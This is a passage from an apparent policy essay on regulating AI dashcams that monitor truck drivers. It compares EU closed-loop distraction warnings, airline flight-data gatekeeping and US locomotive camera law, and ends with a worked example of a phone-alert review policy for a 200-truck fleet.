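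Oversight by a joint union-management committee stops an employer from quietly changing a threshold or switching on a new feature. The committee needs access to the settings, since a presentation won't show recent changes. Its oversight may also delay useful updates, such as better fatigue detection. In the United States, labour law restricts committees that employers set up and control to deal with workers over working conditions. This complicates joint oversight in non-union fleets, where an outside auditor whose reports go to every driver may be legally safer.

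The strictest limit would let an employer keep the cameras only if an independent study showed that they reduced crashes. This would stop an employer from justifying the cameras on safety grounds and keeping them after the safety claims fail. An employer could evade the limit by counting risky-driving events instead of crashes or by using an unusually bad year as the baseline.

The crash condition is also hard to apply fairly. At the mileage and crash rate used earlier, a 200-truck fleet would have about 14 crashes a year. If cameras prevented 20% of them, the fleet would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing no fall in crashes the next year, and might remove cameras that worked. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 25 such fleets, each with a year of data before and after installation. A small fleet should therefore have to join a pooled study and accept its result,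 instead of proving the effect alone.

### The European closed loop

An alert that never leaves the vehicle prevents more misuse than any of these rules, because the employer receives nothing to score, rank or hand to a lawyer. The EU now requires a version of this. All new cars and vans must have a distraction warning system from 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The requirement also covers the vehicle categories that include buses and trucks, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023).

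The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the system to warn drivers when their gaze rests too long on a low zone, which starts 30 degrees below eye level and excludes the windscreen and a margin around it. The threshold is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more and six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h, and difficult conditions can add 1.5 seconds. The warning combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. A truck at 80 km/h covers about 78 metres in 3.5 seconds. That threshold is shorter than the defaults at which Motive and Samsara create an event. A short threshold is easier to defend here because a false warning annoys the driver but doesn't go on anyone's record.

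The rule covers where the driver looks and does not require the vehicle to recognise a phone. A driver who talks with a phone to the ear, or texts with it held up near the windscreen, may never trigger the warning. Manufacturers may add other forms of detection.

Article 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets the privacy terms. The system may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what it needs to work within the closed loop. The data must never be made available to third parties and must be deleted immediately after processing. The technical rules also let the system use camera images, but not to identify the person in them.

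Article 6 doesn't specify whether an employer that owns the truck counts as a third party. An employer could argue that it doesn't, but the duty to delete data immediately should leave it nothing to collect. The larger gap is that these duties fall on vehicle manufacturers, so a haulier can still mount its own camera beside the built-in one, subject to the GDPR. The haulier would have to justify the second camera, which should be harder when the truck already warns the driver.

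#### Doubts about the rule

Critics mostly doubt that anyone will enforce the closed loop. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* reports privacy advocates' complaint that regulators have set up no independent audits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, and The Drive's *In car cameras are now required in Europe* make much the same point. Carscoops also repeats a report from the Belgian broadcaster VRT that Volvo admitted processing driver data on outside servers. If that is right, at least one manufacturer interprets "closed loop" more loosely than most drivers would. The report is second-hand, but a regulator with access to the car's network traffic could check it.

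The complaint about false warnings has some basis in the approval test. A test driver stares at the lap, the central screen and other low points until the system gives a warning or time runs out. The test counts missed warnings but not false ones. By default, the driver has no glasses, hat or beard, although manufacturers may allow them. Manufacturers must separately document how the system performs with a representative range of drivers and design it to minimise false alerts, but the rules set no limit on how many are allowed.

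The rules don't require a warning whenever a driver changes the radio station or glances at a passenger, a fear Reason also reports. A quick look at the radio is too short to require one, and a look at the passenger's face normally falls outside the low zone. Manufacturers can make their systems more sensitive than the minimum, so some cars may still give these warnings.

Depending on the car, drivers can switch off the warning or the whole system until the next start. This makes the system more tolerable for drivers but less reliable for a fleet, which cannot tell who switches it off.

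The mandate is too new to show whether the warnings prevent crashes. EU law requires the Commission to report by 7 July 2027 on whether the safety systems work as intended. It specifically calls for error rates only for the speed-limit system, so the Commission would have to choose to measure them for distraction warnings. Other countries may adopt similar rules before that report. In March 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

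### The private design has weaker evidence

In the NIOSH trial, warning lights alone worked no better than giving drivers no individual feedback, but coaching with video clearly worked better. A fleet that chooses private alerts to protect drivers' privacy may therefore lose the benefit of coaching.

The lights reacted to harsh manoeuvres and not to the driver's attention, so a spoken alert triggered by phone use might work better. Even so, a union that insists on alerts alone, or a regulator that requires them, is relying on an approach nobody has tested properly.

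A closed loop looks least promising for fatigue, because it rules out the call to a manager that helped in the study by Fitzharris and colleagues. A fleet could keep that call by sending a dispatcher the fatigue alert without video, letting the dispatcher arrange a rest stop, and banning the alert's use in discipline.

The other reply is that coaching doesn't need the threat of punishment. If that is right, a trusted colleague could show drivers the clip as effectively as a boss could. The NIOSH trial can't settle this, because its coaches were supervisors. Other transport industries have at least tried to separate coaching from punishment.

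### What airlines do with flight data

Many airlines run a programme called flight operational quality assurance, in which software checks data from the aircraft's recorders and flags any flight that went outside set limits. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, only one representative of the pilots, usually from the union, can see the date, flight number and other details that would identify the crew. This gatekeeper can ask the pilots what happened. Managers learn that a certain landing approach keeps going wrong without learning who flew it.

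The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes a voluntary programme in which the government sees only de-identified, combined data. In its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency promised not to use data from an approved programme in enforcement cases against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. AOPA writes that federal law also forbids airlines from using recorder data for discipline. The 2001 rule restrains only the agency, so a pilot's protection from the airline probably depends mostly on the airline's agreement with the union.

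These protections took about ten years of talks and rule-making with airlines and pilot unions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The unions have stayed with the programme, and in March the Air Line Pilots Association (2026), which represents more than 80,000 pilots, backed the government's continued oversight of it.

Airlines therefore show that an employer can learn from detailed monitoring without letting managers identify the people in it. Trucking could copy the gatekeeper, but some of the rest doesn't carry over:

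- Flight data are numbers, while a clip shows a face. In a 200-truck fleet, a manager would recognise many drivers even if the software blurred them, so the gatekeeper has to keep the video as well as the name.
- Holding a phone at the wheel is usually a choice, and US rules forbid it for truckers. It might well fall under the airlines' exception for deliberate acts. The airline model fits tired drivers and those who misjudge a gap better than those who text.
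- A U.S. Code provision limits the disclosure of flight-data records. Truck coaching records have no comparable federal shield, and a crash victim's lawyers can often get them.

The airline programmes also don't show that a call from a colleague changes behaviour as much as a call from a supervisor. A carrier could test this by randomly assigning drivers who need coaching to a colleague or a supervisor and comparing their later driving.

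### What the locomotive law allows

Congress took a different approach with passenger trains. A December 2015 law, published in the U.S. Code as *Installation of audio and image recording devices* (2021), requires inward- and outward-facing cameras in the controlling cab. It lists what railroads may do with the recordings and bans using them "to retaliate against an employee".

The first permitted purpose on the list, checking that crews follow safety laws and the railroad's own operating rules, covers most of what a manager might want to punish. This weakens the list as a form of purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not serve another. SMART, a rail union, argued that the ban on retaliation should protect employees whose violations turned up on camera. The Federal Railroad Administration disagreed, saying that the ban concerns the kind of retaliation that whistleblower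 law covers and that investigating a safety violation is a proper use of the camera.

The law mainly protects crews from managers who single someone out, and it doesn't separate coaching from punishment. A railroad that uses cab footage for routine rule checks must choose employees at random, by neutral criteria, and finish each check within 72 hours of the end of the shift. These limits keep a manager from spending a month searching a union officer's footage for a mistake.

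The 72-hour limit doesn't apply to accident investigations or to violations of federal safety rules, including those on personal phones. A manager could also single out one person by calling the review an investigation, which the regulations allow separately. The rule leaves out freight locomotives, although the large freight railroads had told the agency they would soon have about 20,500 inward-facing cameras.

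The rule also lacks strong evidence that it improves safety. The agency reviewed the research and could not establish how effective the cameras are. It estimated a net cost of $40.2 million to $85.3 million over ten years but did not quantify the benefits. It expected crews to behave better if they knew that supervisors might check at random. Yet one of its own examples suggests that cameras can record misconduct without deterring it. An engineer covered the cameras he knew about, then appeared to play a game on a personal device while driving a freight train. A ceiling camera that he had apparently missed recorded him.

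The *Locomotive image and audio recording devices* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations was still in force in July 2026, and railroads have until 12 October 2027 to comply.

Random selection would suit trucking if it were used to choose which clips to review. AI cameras check every driver, but supervisors can still show favouritism when they choose whose alerts to follow up. A truck fleet should either review every uploaded clip or have a computer pick a random sample.

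### One phone alert in a 200-truck fleet

The policy below uses a gatekeeper, as airlines do, and reserves discipline for repeated or extreme cases. A fleet could reasonably change the thresholds and time limits, and the workload figures are invented.

The fleet has 200 trucks with dual-facing cameras. The microphones and live view are off, and each cab has a shutter for when the truck is parked. The drivers' union chooses a gatekeeper and a deputy, and the company pays for their time. A driver who doesn't want one of them to watch a clip can ask for the other.

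| When | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The software detects a phone in the driver's hand at 60 mph | Nobody |
| 3 seconds | A voice tells the driver to put the phone down | The driver |
| 8 seconds | The driver is still holding it, so the device uploads a ten-second clip | The driver, who gets a notice |
| Day 1 | The gatekeeper watches the clip and confirms that it shows a phone | The gatekeeper |
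| Day 2 | The gatekeeper sends the clip to the driver, who has three days to dispute it before the deputy | The driver and the gatekeeper |
| Day 6 | The gatekeeper goes over the clip with the driver for 15 minutes | The driver and the gatekeeper |
| Day 36 | The system deletes the clip, and the supplier deletes its copy | |
| Day 90 | The system removes the driver's name from the record | |

If the driver had put the phone down after the voice alert, the device would have sent nothing from the cab except an addition to the depot's anonymous count. Under that rule alone, someone could pick up the phone 20 times a shift for five seconds each without the device ever uploading a clip. It therefore also uploads one at the third phone alert in any shift.

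Suppose the driver explains on day 6 that the dispatcher had texted to ask where the load was. The driver might not have told a supervisor this. The gatekeeper can tell the company, without naming anyone, that dispatchers are texting drivers while they drive, and the company can stop it. This may prevent more phone use than a warning letter would.

After a third confirmed event in 90 days, the gatekeeper gives the safety manager the driver's name, the latest clip and the dates of the earlier ones. The manager may then start ordinary discipline, with the union present. A crash, or a phone still in the driver's hand 30 seconds after the warning, goes to the manager the same day, and the driver stays off the road on full pay until somebody has reviewed the video. Managers would lose some power under these rules, because they would not hear about most first offences and the earlier clips might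 be gone by the third.

The gatekeeper might wrongly reject clips of friends, so an outside auditor rechecks a random tenth of the rejected clips, which the system keeps for a week. Every month the joint committee publishes the number of uploads, the share that were wrong and any change in settings. If fewer than half the uploads are correct, the fleet stops uploading clips until the supplier fixes the problem, but keeps the voice alerts on.

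If the cameras upload 100 clips a week and 60 actually show a phone, a gatekeeper who catches 90% of the errors will pass on 64 clips, four of them wrong. The drivers can dispute those four. At a minute to check each upload and 15 minutes to coach each driver, the work takes about 18 hours a week. At $40 an hour, that is roughly $37,000 a year, or $184 a truck, on top of a camera subscription of perhaps $480. Most of the labor cost is coaching, which any fleet should be paying for if it wants the results the trials found.

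The video is normally deleted after five weeks, and after 90 days the only remaining record of the event is its count in the depot's phone-use total. A crash or a likely lawsuit suspends these deletion dates, and the clip stays in a locked file until the claim is over or the deadline for suing has passed.
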